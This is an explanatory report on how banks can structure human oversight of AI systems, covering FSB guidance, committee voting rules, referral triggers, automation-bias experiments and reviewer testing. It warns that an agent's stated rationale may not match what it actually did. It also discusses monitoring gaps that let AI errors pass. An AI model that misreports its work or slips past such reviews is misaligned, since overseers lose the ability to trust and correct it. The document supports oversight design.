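At the bank whose AI agent writes fraud-detection rules, the fraud team approves the agent's rules rather than reviewing individual signals. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI as human oversight reaches its limits* reports that the bank's systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day from payments and digital banking, too many for people to review one by one. The agent has helped to write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and helped to cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier. A before-and-after comparison at one bank can't show how much of that reduction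 was due to the agent, or to the people approving its rules.

The agent might propose blocking card payments above $400 at petrol stations after midnight, which would stop 3,000 payments a month. If the rule is bad, one careless approval affects all 3,000. But the reviewers have a much better way to find the mistake than a credit committee does, because they can run the rule on last year's payments, where the bank already knows which ones were fraudulent, and count the honest customers it would have stopped. They should also have to approve deleting old rules, since nobody will look at the payments that a deletion lets through.

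A veto over a model stops the bank from using it at all. The June 2026 draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes a large international bank that built a machine learning model for its trading business. In tests, the new model did not consistently beat the simpler one already in use, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in practice. The new model was also harder to assess, so the bank postponed it and kept the old one. Refusing the new model was fairly easy because the old one still worked. Stopping a model that already makes thousands of decisions a day is much harder, unless the bank has kept a replacement.

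A portfolio limit can stop loans that are individually sound. If a bank has already made 60 good loans on office buildings, a committee that judges each loan separately has no reason to refuse a good 61st. If the bank limits office loans to 10% of all lending, the committee can refuse the loan because it would exceed the limit.

Many banks will need several of these powers and a way to move from one to another. In the earlier example, the committee vetoed 40 restaurant loans in a year. It would have done better to stop the bank from using the model for restaurants after the first few vetoes.

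### The six forms of human oversight

The FSB draft lists six common forms of human oversight under Sound Practice 10. They correspond roughly to powers that earlier sections describe.

| Form | What people do | Example in the draft | Closest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | Approving a health insurance claim | Prior approval |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while AI helps them monitor | Staff respond to automated alerts | None; it supplies warnings |
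| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or when necessary | Staff take over from a chatbot when a customer is frustrated | Veto or override in some cases |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much the AI may do alone | Overseeing AI agents | Limits set in advance |
| Kill switch | Halt the system or reduce what it does | Disabling algorithmic trading | Veto over a whole system |
| Contestability | Hear customers' appeals | A customer suspects bias in a refused loan | Appeal |

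A bank can combine these forms, and probably should for lending. The draft recommends human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as it does for a $5 million loan. For small loans, staff might review only the doubtful cases, and refused customers could appeal. The list is less helpful on the details of each form. For example, "human-on-the-loop" covers both an officer who can stop a loan before the bank makes it and one who reads a report about it a month later.

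The FSB published its final version in October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), human oversight is still the tenth of 12 voluntary practices, and firms should match it to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use. CNA reported that the final version describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. The final version also drops the draft's advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees".

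According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB's final report warns that an AI agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A committee that approves an agent should therefore make the approval lapse when the bank gives the agent a new tool. The FSB's practices aren't binding, but in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden expected the draft to influence supervisors.

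### Which cases people see

Most referral triggers start with the amount. An amount is easy to check and doesn't depend on the model, but a banker can avoid the trigger by splitting a $1.8 million loan into two loans of $900,000. The bank should therefore add up everything that the borrower and its related companies owe. US law does this for loans to a bank's own directors, executives and large shareholders. A majority of the entire board must approve in advance any loan that would take such a person's total borrowing, including that of companies they control, above a threshold of at most $500,000.

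A trigger based on the risk grade sends a small loan to a weak company higher up than a larger loan to a strong one. The bank can also refer a case when the model's confidence is low, which the FSB draft suggests for human-on-the-loop oversight. In *Response to Consultation*, governance adviser Shankar S objected that a confidence score is the system's assessment of itself. A case will therefore not be referred if the system is wrong but its confidence is high, and if many banks use the same badly calibrated model, they will all miss its errors at the same time.

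In the earlier loan example, 20 of the 30 bad loans were close to the model's cut-off, but the other 10 were among 800 that looked safe. A trigger based on the score alone would not flag any of those 10 for review. They might include a loan to a company whose debt the software had misread, because the wrong figure would make the model more confident that the loan was safe.

Shankar S proposes asking whether three things are independent of the AI: what triggers the review, what information the reviewer gets, and the reviewer's means of stopping the system. A trigger based on the loan amount in the signed application is independent, unlike one based on the model's own confidence. A credit paper written by the AI is not independent information, so the committee should also receive the company's accounts. A bank would be unwise to drop the confidence trigger for failing this test, since loans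 near the cut-off were eight times as likely to be bad as the rest. Shankar S would let the bank keep the trigger but count it as part of the system, and make up for the lack of independence in other ways.

Unusual data can be a more independent trigger, because the bank can detect it with a simple check separate from the model. The bank can refer any company whose sales have changed sharply in a year or whose figures lie outside the range of the model's training data. It may also refer cases where a mistake would be unusually harmful to the customer, for instance if the owner has pledged the family home or the bank is about to withdraw an overdraft the company uses to pay wages.

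A random sample covers what the other triggers miss, but it catches few bad loans. If reviewers check 5% of the 800 safe-looking loans, they will see 40 loans, including an average of 0.5 bad ones. The sample is useful mainly as a warning that the model has broken down. If a tenth of the supposedly safe loans were bad, it would contain about four bad loans. The sample should also include some of the model's refusals.

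### Who votes, and how

Committees often include people from both the business side and risk and compliance. The business side knows the client and brings most of the soft information, but it also has sales targets. German supervisory rules have long dealt with this conflict by requiring two approvals for a loan of significant risk, one from the lending side and one from a separate risk side. If a committee decides, its voting rules must prevent the lending side from outvoting the risk side.

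A member's independence depends more on who sets their pay and can promote them than on their job title. A risk officer whose bonus rises with the branch's lending is not independent of the sales target. The FSB draft calls for reviewers to have an incentive to intervene, as well as the ability and authority. It also recommends that the staff who monitor an AI system should not have helped to build it. A data scientist who developed the credit model can explain it to the committee, but shouldn't vote on whether to trust it.

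A majority vote lets three bankers approve a loan over the objections of two risk officers. A unanimity rule gives every member a veto, which the earlier calculation showed to be expensive on ordinary loans. A bank can also give a veto to the chief risk officer alone, as the European Banking Authority's guidelines permit. This makes one named person accountable for a refusal, but that person can be mistaken or give in when the chief executive wants the loan. The German rule is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the risk side from being outvoted without giving every member a veto.

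The quorum (the number of members who have to attend) can change the voting rule without anybody noticing. Blocking a loan after two objections is the same as requiring four approvals, as long as all five members vote. If only three attend, blocking a loan takes a majority. With the error rates from the earlier example and independent errors, the committee would then stop 35% of bad loans instead of 66%. If the bank requires four approvals, three members can't approve anything, so the loan has to wait. American law takes this stricter approach to insiders' loans by requiring approval from a majority of the entire board, so an absent director has the same effect as one who votes no.

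### Silence, ties and second attempts

If a committee misses its deadline on a new loan, the loan should normally wait. If silence meant approval, a banker could get a weak proposal approved by sending it to the committee the day before a holiday. But waiting lets a member block a loan without giving a reason, just by never answering. The bank can prevent this by passing overdue cases to a named senior person, and it can do the same with tied votes. Under the German rules, when the lending side and the risk side disagree, the bank has to refuse the loan or pass it to a higher level.

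Existing customers need a different default. If a company's overdraft expires before the committee has met, ending it could leave staff unpaid and turn a healthy borrower into a bad credit risk. A short extension on the same terms is safer for both the lender and the company.

The rules also have to limit second attempts. Suppose two committees each stop 66% of bad loans, and a banker can take a loan refused by one to the other. If their errors are independent, together they will stop only 44%, because approval from either is enough. Sah and Stiglitz call this structure a polyarchy, and a bank can create one by accident if it lets bankers choose where to submit a case. A refused loan should therefore return to the same committee, and only with new facts or new terms. If the chief risk officer has vetoed it, only the board or one of its committees should be able to reverse the veto, since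 a head of lending would be judging an objection to their own department's work.

The committee needs to record the real reason for each veto. The FSB draft recommends tracking when people override the AI, looking for patterns and using them to improve both the system and the oversight. But if a bank retrains its model on vetoed loans as if they had defaulted, the model will learn to repeat the committee's mistakes.

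### A specimen charter

The following charter is for a fictional bank that uses AI to help it lend to companies. A larger or smaller bank would set different amounts.

1. The committee decides on every loan that would bring a company's total borrowing from the bank above $1 million. It can approve the loan, refuse it, change its terms or send the paper back.
2. A credit officer, with the same powers, decides on a smaller loan if the company is in one of the two weakest grades the bank accepts, if its score is within ten points of the cut-off, if a main figure in its accounts has changed by more than 20% in a year, or if the owner has pledged a home. The officer also decides on a random 5% of the remaining applications, including ones the AI would refuse. Any refused company can ask an officer to review its case.
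3. The committee has two members from corporate lending, two from credit risk and one from compliance. Nobody votes on a loan that they proposed or that counts towards their bonus.
4. A loan needs four votes in favour. Absences and abstentions do not count as votes in favour.
5. The chief risk officer can veto an approved loan within two working days by giving written reasons. Otherwise the loan goes ahead.
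6. The committee decides within five working days of receiving a complete paper. If it does not, the loan waits and the chief risk officer calls a meeting within two more days. An expiring credit line continues for up to 30 days on the same terms.
7. A refused loan can return once within six months, to the same committee, with new facts or new terms. Only the board's risk committee can reverse a veto by the chief risk officer.
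8. The secretary records the AI's recommendation and the version of the model, each vote, the actual reason for a refusal, the evidence for it, and what would change the decision.
9. If reviewers find the same fault in the AI's work three times in a quarter, the bank stops using the AI for cases of that kind until an independent team has reported on it.

Clause 4 requires four votes to approve a loan, which protects the risk side without a separate rule. Corporate lending and compliance have only three votes between them, so they can't approve a loan that both risk members oppose. Clause 5 gives the chief risk officer a veto in the strict sense, meaning that the loan proceeds unless the officer objects. This default is acceptable because the committee has already approved the loan.

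### Two applications under the charter

The packaging company's $5 million credit line goes to the committee because of its size. The AI recommends approval. One of the risk members is ill, so four members attend. A member from corporate lending mentions that the finance director is about to resign over how the company books its sales. Three members still vote yes, and the other risk member votes no. Under clause 4 the bank refuses the credit line, although a simple majority would have approved it.

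The secretary writes down the actual reason, doubt about how the company records its revenue, and notes that a letter from the auditors could change the decision. Three weeks later the company supplies one. It had booked $600,000 of sales too early, and the corrected accounts lower its grade but leave it above the cut-off. The banker then proposes a $4 million credit line on the condition that the company send accounts every quarter. All five members attend and four vote yes. The chief risk officer does not object, so the bank makes the loan.

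The charter worked, but partly by luck. Had the absent risk member attended and voted yes the first time, the bank would have lent $5 million on faulty accounts. A sound borrower might also have gone to another bank because of the three-week delay. Absences cause more problems under a stricter voting rule, so a bank that adopts one should probably appoint substitutes.

In the second case, a haulage firm asks for $300,000. It recently changed the end of its financial year, so its latest accounts cover only nine months. The software compares them with the previous twelve months, calculates a 25% fall in sales, and recommends refusal with high confidence. The loan is small and the score is far from the cut-off, but any fall in sales of more than 20% sends the case to a credit officer. The officer notices the dates, corrects the figures and runs the software again. It now recommends approval,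 and the officer approves the loan.

This is the third such error in the quarter, so the bank also stops letting the AI decide on companies with short accounting periods.

If the accounts had covered ten months, sales would have appeared to fall by about 17%, too little to set off the trigger. The haulage firm would have had a one-in-twenty chance of being in the random sample. Otherwise it would have had to ask for a review, possibly without knowing what had gone wrong. The bank could lower the trigger to 10%, but officers would also spend time on many companies that simply had a good or bad year.

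### When closing the file is the risky act

A bank that copied this charter for money-laundering alerts would put the safeguards in the wrong place. In lending, the bank takes a risk when it approves a loan, but with an alert it takes a risk when an analyst closes it as harmless. Closing an alert should therefore require a second signature, while any one analyst should be able to escalate it.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 alerts, of which 50 concern real money laundering. An analyst escalates 80% of the real cases and 5% of the false alerts, which leaves 10 real cases wrongly closed. A second analyst who independently checks every closed alert, with the same error rates, would catch 8 of those 10, but would also have to review about 912 alerts and would escalate about 45 more false ones. The bank might reasonably limit second checks to alerts involving large sums or high-risk customers, plus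 a random sample of the rest. The sample needs to include alerts that an AI system confidently recommended closing, for the reason Shankar S gives.

The committee's membership also changes. A relationship manager can explain why a customer received $200,000 from abroad, but should have no vote on whether to close the alert. If nobody answers in time, the alert should stay open and go to a more senior person. British law uses the opposite default at a later stage. A bank that asks the National Crime Agency for consent to a suspicious transaction can go ahead if it hears nothing for seven working days. This keeps a busy agency from freezing customers' money indefinitely, but it doesn't justify a bank leaving its own alerts unread.

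A bank generally must not tell customers that it has reported them, so they can do little to correct its mistakes, and contestability, the last of the FSB's six forms, is mostly unavailable. The bank has to find more of its errors itself, which makes records of closed alerts more important. US agencies confirmed in October 2025 that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report, but a bank that keeps no record can't later check whether its analysts were right.

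A bank can also miss money laundering by changing the rule that creates the alerts. If it raises the review threshold for cash deposits from $8,000 to $10,000, every deposit in between goes through without an alert, which has the same effect as closing all those alerts unread. An analyst who needs a colleague's signature to close a single alert should not be able to make that change alone, and neither should an AI agent. Before approving the change, compliance staff can use the fraud team's method and apply the new threshold to last year's deposits to see which of the bank's reports to the authorities would not have been made.

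## What keeps reviewers from approving by habit?

A charter can give a credit officer the power to refuse a loan, but the officer may still approve it without reading the file. Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders have begun to worry about staff who stop noticing the mistakes of a model that is usually right. Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly on doctors and people recruited online. Almost all of these remedies take up reviewers' time. Explanations, probably the most popular remedy, can make people accept more bad advice.

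### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

Officers who read the AI's recommendation first tend to start from it and look for reasons to disagree. If they write down their own view before reading it, they can compare the two.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 American physicians did better when they diagnosed written cases before or after seeing an analysis from a customised version of GPT-4. Those who diagnosed first scored 75% alone and 82% after seeing the analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%, a 3-point difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. Among physicians who followed the instructions, diagnosing first took about 15% longer per case.

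The AI scored about 87% by itself, so the physicians mostly gained by relying on it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about protection against wrong advice. The physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system, and the AI unexpectedly tended to repeat them. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A bank that records its officers' first judgements should keep them out of the AI's prompt.

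People may also abandon a good answer after writing it down. Noti and Chen re-examined an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break their release terms, then saw an algorithm's prediction and could revise their own. In 36% of cases, the person's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases the person then made it worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, participants who had made their own estimates gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own.

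Still, the bank can count how often officers abandon a right answer only if it records their first judgements. For the packaging company's $5 million credit line, each member could read the accounts and write down a provisional vote before opening the AI's paper. That might take five people an extra half hour each, which is reasonable for a loan of that size but not for a small one.

### Steps that slow down a quick yes

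Recording a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing, a term for any step that makes people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three kinds. In the study, 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then revise.

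When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion identified the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people with a forcing step and 49% for people with no AI. The forcing steps therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the questions, accuracy was about the same with a forcing step (57%) as with an immediate suggestion (56%). This implies that people with a forcing step were right less often when the AI was right, at roughly 67% against 72%. They also found the system more complex.

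A lender might accept forcing steps that lose about 5 points on right advice but gain 19 on wrong advice, a ratio of nearly 4 to 1. In the loan example, the ratio needed to break even was 2.16 to 1 when 3% of the recommended loans were bad, and 6.6 to 1 when only 1% were. On these figures, forcing would help with the weaker model, whose recommendations included more bad loans, and lose money with the better one. However, the 19 and 5 point figures come from people choosing ingredients, which is very different from lending, and the 5-point loss is small enough to be due to chance.

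Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites evidence that forcing can even increase automation bias, and that physicians develop "alert fatigue". People may also be poor judges of whether forcing helps them. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019), physicians who did a debiasing exercise without any AI thought it worked, but their diagnoses were no more accurate.

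Experiments on people recruited online may exaggerate automation bias, because those people have little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers 13 studies that looked for this bias. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Bankers may therefore need less forcing than the people choosing ingredients, though the radiologists and dermatologists described earlier were experts too.

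### Confidence scores and explanations

Lenders could also show reviewers the model's confidence so they can focus on doubtful cases. Buçinca's team displayed the AI's confidence when it was low, but this worked no better than an explanation alone.

A more recent trial had a better result with a signal from outside the model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases and let them consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers had planted a serious error in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models of different families. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others' (95% confidence interval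 1.4 to 13.9).

The physicians with the traffic light got both pieces of information, so the trial can't show which one helped. Errors were also far more common than a bank would tolerate. But the result fits Shankar S's argument that a system's confidence in itself is a poor trigger for review. The method needs three more model runs per case, and the light can turn green when all the models make the same mistake.

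A green light of this kind could be very persuasive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined its assessments of the photographs and the specifications. They chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. People followed the AI more when they could see that the assessments agreed, even though agreement didn't make it more likely to be right. Seeing a disagreement did not change their behavior. The parts of a credit paper can also agree and all be wrong, as with the misread debt figure.

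Mishra's team also found that written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations improved accuracy overall, but so will anything that makes people follow a mostly correct AI more often. The lender, however, wanted reviewers to notice the bad cases.

Explanations seem to help when they make checking easy. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. A phrase like "robust cash generation" doesn't make checking easier, but a link to the cash flow figure in the company's accounts might.

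A better display can raise reviewers' confidence more than their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of an AI agent's work to show the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people programmed with an AI agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some had run only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others had seen evidence of the defect but misread it. An officer's assurance that the paper under review "looked fine" is therefore poor evidence that the paper is sound.

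Warning reviewers that the AI can be wrong costs almost nothing. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments, set in medicine, in which warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI. Stating the AI's risk of error worked better than stating its accuracy. A bank could tell its officers that the software misreads one set of accounts in 20, instead of saying that it is 95% accurate.

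### Making reviewers answer for a yes

Telling people they are responsible for a decision may not make them as careful as many banks would expect. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 physicians in China each diagnose ten written cases, see advice from GPT-5.2 and then revise the diagnosis if they wished. A statement that the physician bore full responsibility made almost no difference to final accuracy (59.6%, against 59.2% in the control group). Sharing responsibility equally between physicians and the AI's developers may have lowered accuracy (49.6%), although that difference could be chance. A fourth group saw a prompt about responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI, and their accuracy was 71.7%.

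The prompt seems more promising than the general statement, but each group had only 24 physicians. Physicians who saw the prompt also agreed with the AI more often and changed more of their answers than the control group did, so some of the gain may have come from accepting good advice rather than resisting bad advice. A prompt that appears only when the physician and the AI disagree can't help when both have made the same mistake.

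There is less evidence for written justifications than their popularity suggests. Liu and Wu did not ask anyone to write down their reasons, and the loan-evaluator experiment by Wang and colleagues did not test an instruction to disagree. Banks also often ask for written justifications in a way that could backfire. If only a refusal needs a written reason, approving is easier, especially when reviewers are short of time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort.

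A bank can reduce this imbalance by asking for evidence whether the reviewer approves or rejects the advice. Devin (2026) argues in *Response To the Financial Stability Board Consultation On Sound Practices* that a bare record of approval doesn't show that anybody tested the AI's output. But a reviewer can ask a language model to write plausible reasons. It would be harder to fake the result of a specific check, such as the debt figure the officer typed in from the signed accounts.

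Paying for correct answers can also help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which payment made people likelier to override AI advice and more accurate when they had it. Payment did much less to restore their willingness to admit doubt. In one experiment without payment, people declined to answer 35% of the time on their own but only 1% of the time with AI advice. Payment raised the rate with advice to 7%. A credit committee can say "I don't know" by sending a proposal back, and a bank could count how often that happens after it introduces AI drafts.

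### Planting errors among the real files

Airports face an extreme version of this problem, because almost no bag contains a bomb. Many use a system that projects stored X-ray images of weapons onto the images of passengers' bags, then tells the screener whether the threat was real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require this system, and that airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too many threats. Some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective.

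Planting errors counters a well-known weakness in visual search. People detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, such as in 2% of images instead of 50%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms. Planting errors should therefore make reviewers catch more bad cases but also veto more good ones.

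A bank could test its reviewers by planting errors in AI papers. A control team would alter one figure in a copy of a paper, for instance by leaving a $2 million debt out of the total, and send it to an officer among the real files. The team would keep the true version and step in before the officer's decision reached a customer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that medical laboratories work under a similar rule. Along with patients' samples, they must test samples whose results the inspectors already know, or face sanctions.

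*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts check a language model by planting errors in some of its assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They were better at noticing when the AI had reported something that wasn't there (51%) than when it had missed something (40%). They changed their own ratings only slightly more often for wrong assessments (21%) than for correct ones (17%), so people can notice a problem without acting on it.

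### Remedies for one person and remedies for five

The experiments on first judgements, forcing steps, displays and responsibility prompts all tested people working alone. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* comes a little closer to a committee, because radiologists checked a first reader's opinion of a mammogram, and that reader was either an AI or another radiologist. These second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a person. This is encouraging for a bank whose officers check an AI's draft, though only four second readers took part.

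Some of these remedies might work better on committees than on individuals. If members hand in written votes before the meeting, a junior member can't quietly drop a doubt after hearing the most senior one speak. Others could fail because each member leaves the work to the rest. The chair could deal with that by giving each member a specific check, such as comparing the debts with the accounts or confirming who owns the company.

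### How a bank can tell whether its veto works

Banks usually know their override rate, but it is a poor measure of how carefully officers review the AI's advice. If officers veto 1% of its recommendations, the AI may be excellent or the officers may be approving by habit. A high rate is no easier to interpret. Mishra and colleagues report that people judging used cars overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%. They rejected the AI's advice more often than it was wrong, which looks vigilant, but they caught only about 39% of its errors and rejected about 28% of its correct advice. That ratio of 1.4 would lose money in the loan example.

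The bank needs to know whether its reviewers can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance. The bank can judge this fairly well by using four measures together.

- **Catch rate on planted errors:** the share of deliberately altered papers that an officer stops.
- **Later performance of overrides:** how loans turned out when staff went against the AI. For vetoes, the bank has to fund a few at random or compare strict officers with lenient ones.
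- **Time per file:** the median time an officer has a paper open before approving it.
- **Differences between reviewers:** how far officers vary on files that the bank assigned to them at random.

Suppose three officers each review 2,000 recommended loans in a year, assigned at random, along with 100 papers containing a planted error.

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real loans vetoed | 20 (1%) | 20 (1%) | 160 (8%) |
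| Planted errors caught | 80% | 16% | 80% |
| Median time per file | 14 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Approved loans that later went bad | 55 | 59 | 48 |

Officers A and B have the same override rate, and their loans performed almost equally well. The bank could watch repayments for years without learning that B hardly reads the papers. The planted errors reveal this within months, because even with 25 errors, the gap between catch rates of 80% and 16% would be far too large to blame on chance. B spends three minutes per file, which suggests why B misses so many errors, but a short review time alone would not prove carelessness, because an experienced officer may know exactly where to look.

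Officer C catches as many planted errors as A but vetoes 140 more real loans. Of those 140 loans, 7 were bad, or 5%, which is below the 6.25% needed to break even. At the earlier prices, the extra vetoes saved the bank $315,000 but gave up $399,000. A difference of 7 bad loans could easily be due to chance, so the bank should ask C what prompted the extra vetoes and collect another year or two of results before telling C to be more lenient.

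The planted errors cost about $15,000 per officer at $150 a review, and they test only the kinds of mistake the control team thinks to plant. If a tenth of the bad recommendations come from misread figures, an officer who catches 80% of those stops only 8% of the bad loans that way. The other nine-tenths may have accurate papers. A committee that sees 60 loans a year could take only a handful of planted papers before its members began to treat each paper as a test.

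Time per file is also a check on whether the bank's managers give reviewers enough time. If B has a quota of 150 files a day, B can spend only 3 minutes on each, and so could anyone who replaced B under the same quota.

### Overrides as evidence about the model

American supervisors used to treat overrides mainly as a sign of trouble in the model. Under the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 guidance of April 2011, an override indicated that the model had limitations or was in some respect not working as intended. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* adopted the same approach in 2017. Banks were supposed to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how they performed. If staff overrode a model often, or if their overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision.

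This makes sense for faults like the one with restaurant loans. But supervisors drew no such conclusion from a lack of overrides, so a bank whose staff approved everything had nothing to explain under this passage. The bank can compare reviewers to decide where the fault lies. If all three officers veto 8% of the loans, and mostly the same kind of loan, the fault is more likely in the model, but if only C vetoes that many, it is probably in C's judgment.

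The 2011 guidance also noted that staff are less likely to challenge a model when its result is to their advantage. A banker with a sales target will challenge a wrong refusal but let a wrong approval pass, so the bank will have plenty of evidence about wrong refusals and very little about wrong approvals. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's 2026 replacement, has no passage on overrides.

### Staff who rarely decide alone

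Reviewers need skill to recognise a bad loan, and they may lose that skill if software makes most of the first judgements. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The software may not account for the whole drop, because the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, and patients or workloads may have changed at the same time.

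Radiology may have the same problem. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that clinicians who rely too much on AI can be less vigilant when working without it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, more experienced participants relied on the AI less, so experience also seems to protect people while the AI is running. If so, a bank that lets its officers' skills fade will weaken its veto even if it never turns the AI off.

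Lenders could lose skill without noticing, because loans go bad too slowly to give officers quick feedback on their judgement. New analysts who have only worked with the software may not gain that skill.

Practice is the obvious remedy, and a bank can combine it with recording officers' first judgements. On a random 5% of files, the software could hide its recommendation until the officer has decided, then show it and let the officer revise. For an officer with 2,000 files a year, that means about two a week. The customer still benefits from both opinions, and the bank gets a yearly record of how well each officer judges alone. If an officer's unaided decisions get worse, the bank can arrange more practice before it relies on that officer to catch a serious error.

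## Can a veto work when AI agents act faster than people can review?

Planted errors, first judgements and time records all depend on a person opening each file before the bank acts on it. AI agents can weaken these checks by writing the whole file, which leaves the reviewer nothing else to go by, or by acting on their own, so the money may be gone before anybody looks. Nobody can review thousands of actions a day carefully enough to veto the bad ones. But people can still refuse to connect an agent to a payment system, limit how much it may spend, and require human approval for the few actions that would be hard to reverse.

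### When the AI writes the whole file

Suppose one agent reads the packaging company's accounts, a second calculates the ratios and a third writes the credit paper. As with the misread debt figure, a mistake by the first agent will affect the whole paper, and a committee member who asks the system to confirm the figure will get the same wrong answer. If an analyst had written the paper, the member could at least have questioned someone who had worked with the accounts.

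Ramasamy S, who responded as an individual to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, wrote that many such errors arise where AI components connect. Information gets lost there, and because banks tend to list, validate and assign responsibility for their models one at a time, a fault that arises between two models may be nobody's responsibility.

Ramasamy S also wanted the Financial Stability Board to distinguish a generated rationale from a verified explanation. An agent's statement that it checked the debt against the audited accounts is only a generated rationale. A server log showing which file the agent opened is much better evidence, because the agent didn't write it. In its June draft, the Board suggested recording both an agent's reasoning at each decision point and the data and tools it used. A committee should trust the record of data and tools more, but it still needs the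 company's own accounts.

Checking everything the agent did is much less practical. The Board noted that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make an error in any of them. If an agent takes 200 steps and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, about 18% of its runs will contain at least one error. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, that share rises to 87%. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself, so real agents may do better. At ten seconds a step, a person would need about 33 minutes to check a single run.

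### How many reviewers would it take?

A bank that receives *a* alerts a day, each taking *m* minutes to review, needs *a* × *m* / (60 × *h*) reviewers, where *h* is the number of hours each reviewer has for reviewing alerts per day. The following invented example assumes six hours per reviewer.

| | Alerts a day | Minutes per alert | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts investigate every alert | 2,400 | 15 | 100 |
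| An agent investigates and analysts check its conclusion | 2,400 | 5 | 34 |
| The same, after the bank widens its monitoring | 12,000 | 5 | 167 |

At first, the agent cuts the number of reviewers the bank needs by two-thirds. But once an investigation costs almost nothing, the bank has a good reason to examine more payments, and then it needs more reviewers than it had before it used the agent. If it keeps only 34 reviewers, they have about a minute for each alert.

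They could instead spend the full five minutes on about 2,450 alerts, a fifth of the total. Suppose they catch 40% of the agent's mistakes in the alerts they review. They would catch only about 8% of all its mistakes if the bank picked those alerts at random, but 28% if it could pick a fifth that contained 70% of the mistakes. Good referral triggers therefore matter more as volume grows.

The default rule determines what happens to the other four-fifths of the alerts. If the agent needs approval to close an alert, the backlog grows by about 9,550 alerts a day. If the analysts can only veto a closure before a deadline, the agent closes those alerts without an analyst having read them.

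Drafting already outpaces review in some firms. The June draft describes a large insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary underwriting assessments. Its AI drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, a task that used to take staff one to three days. The underwriting team still reviews the drafts. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, the team needs 1,000 hours a month to review them all, and a faster model would not reduce that time.

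### The Board's guidance, from June to October

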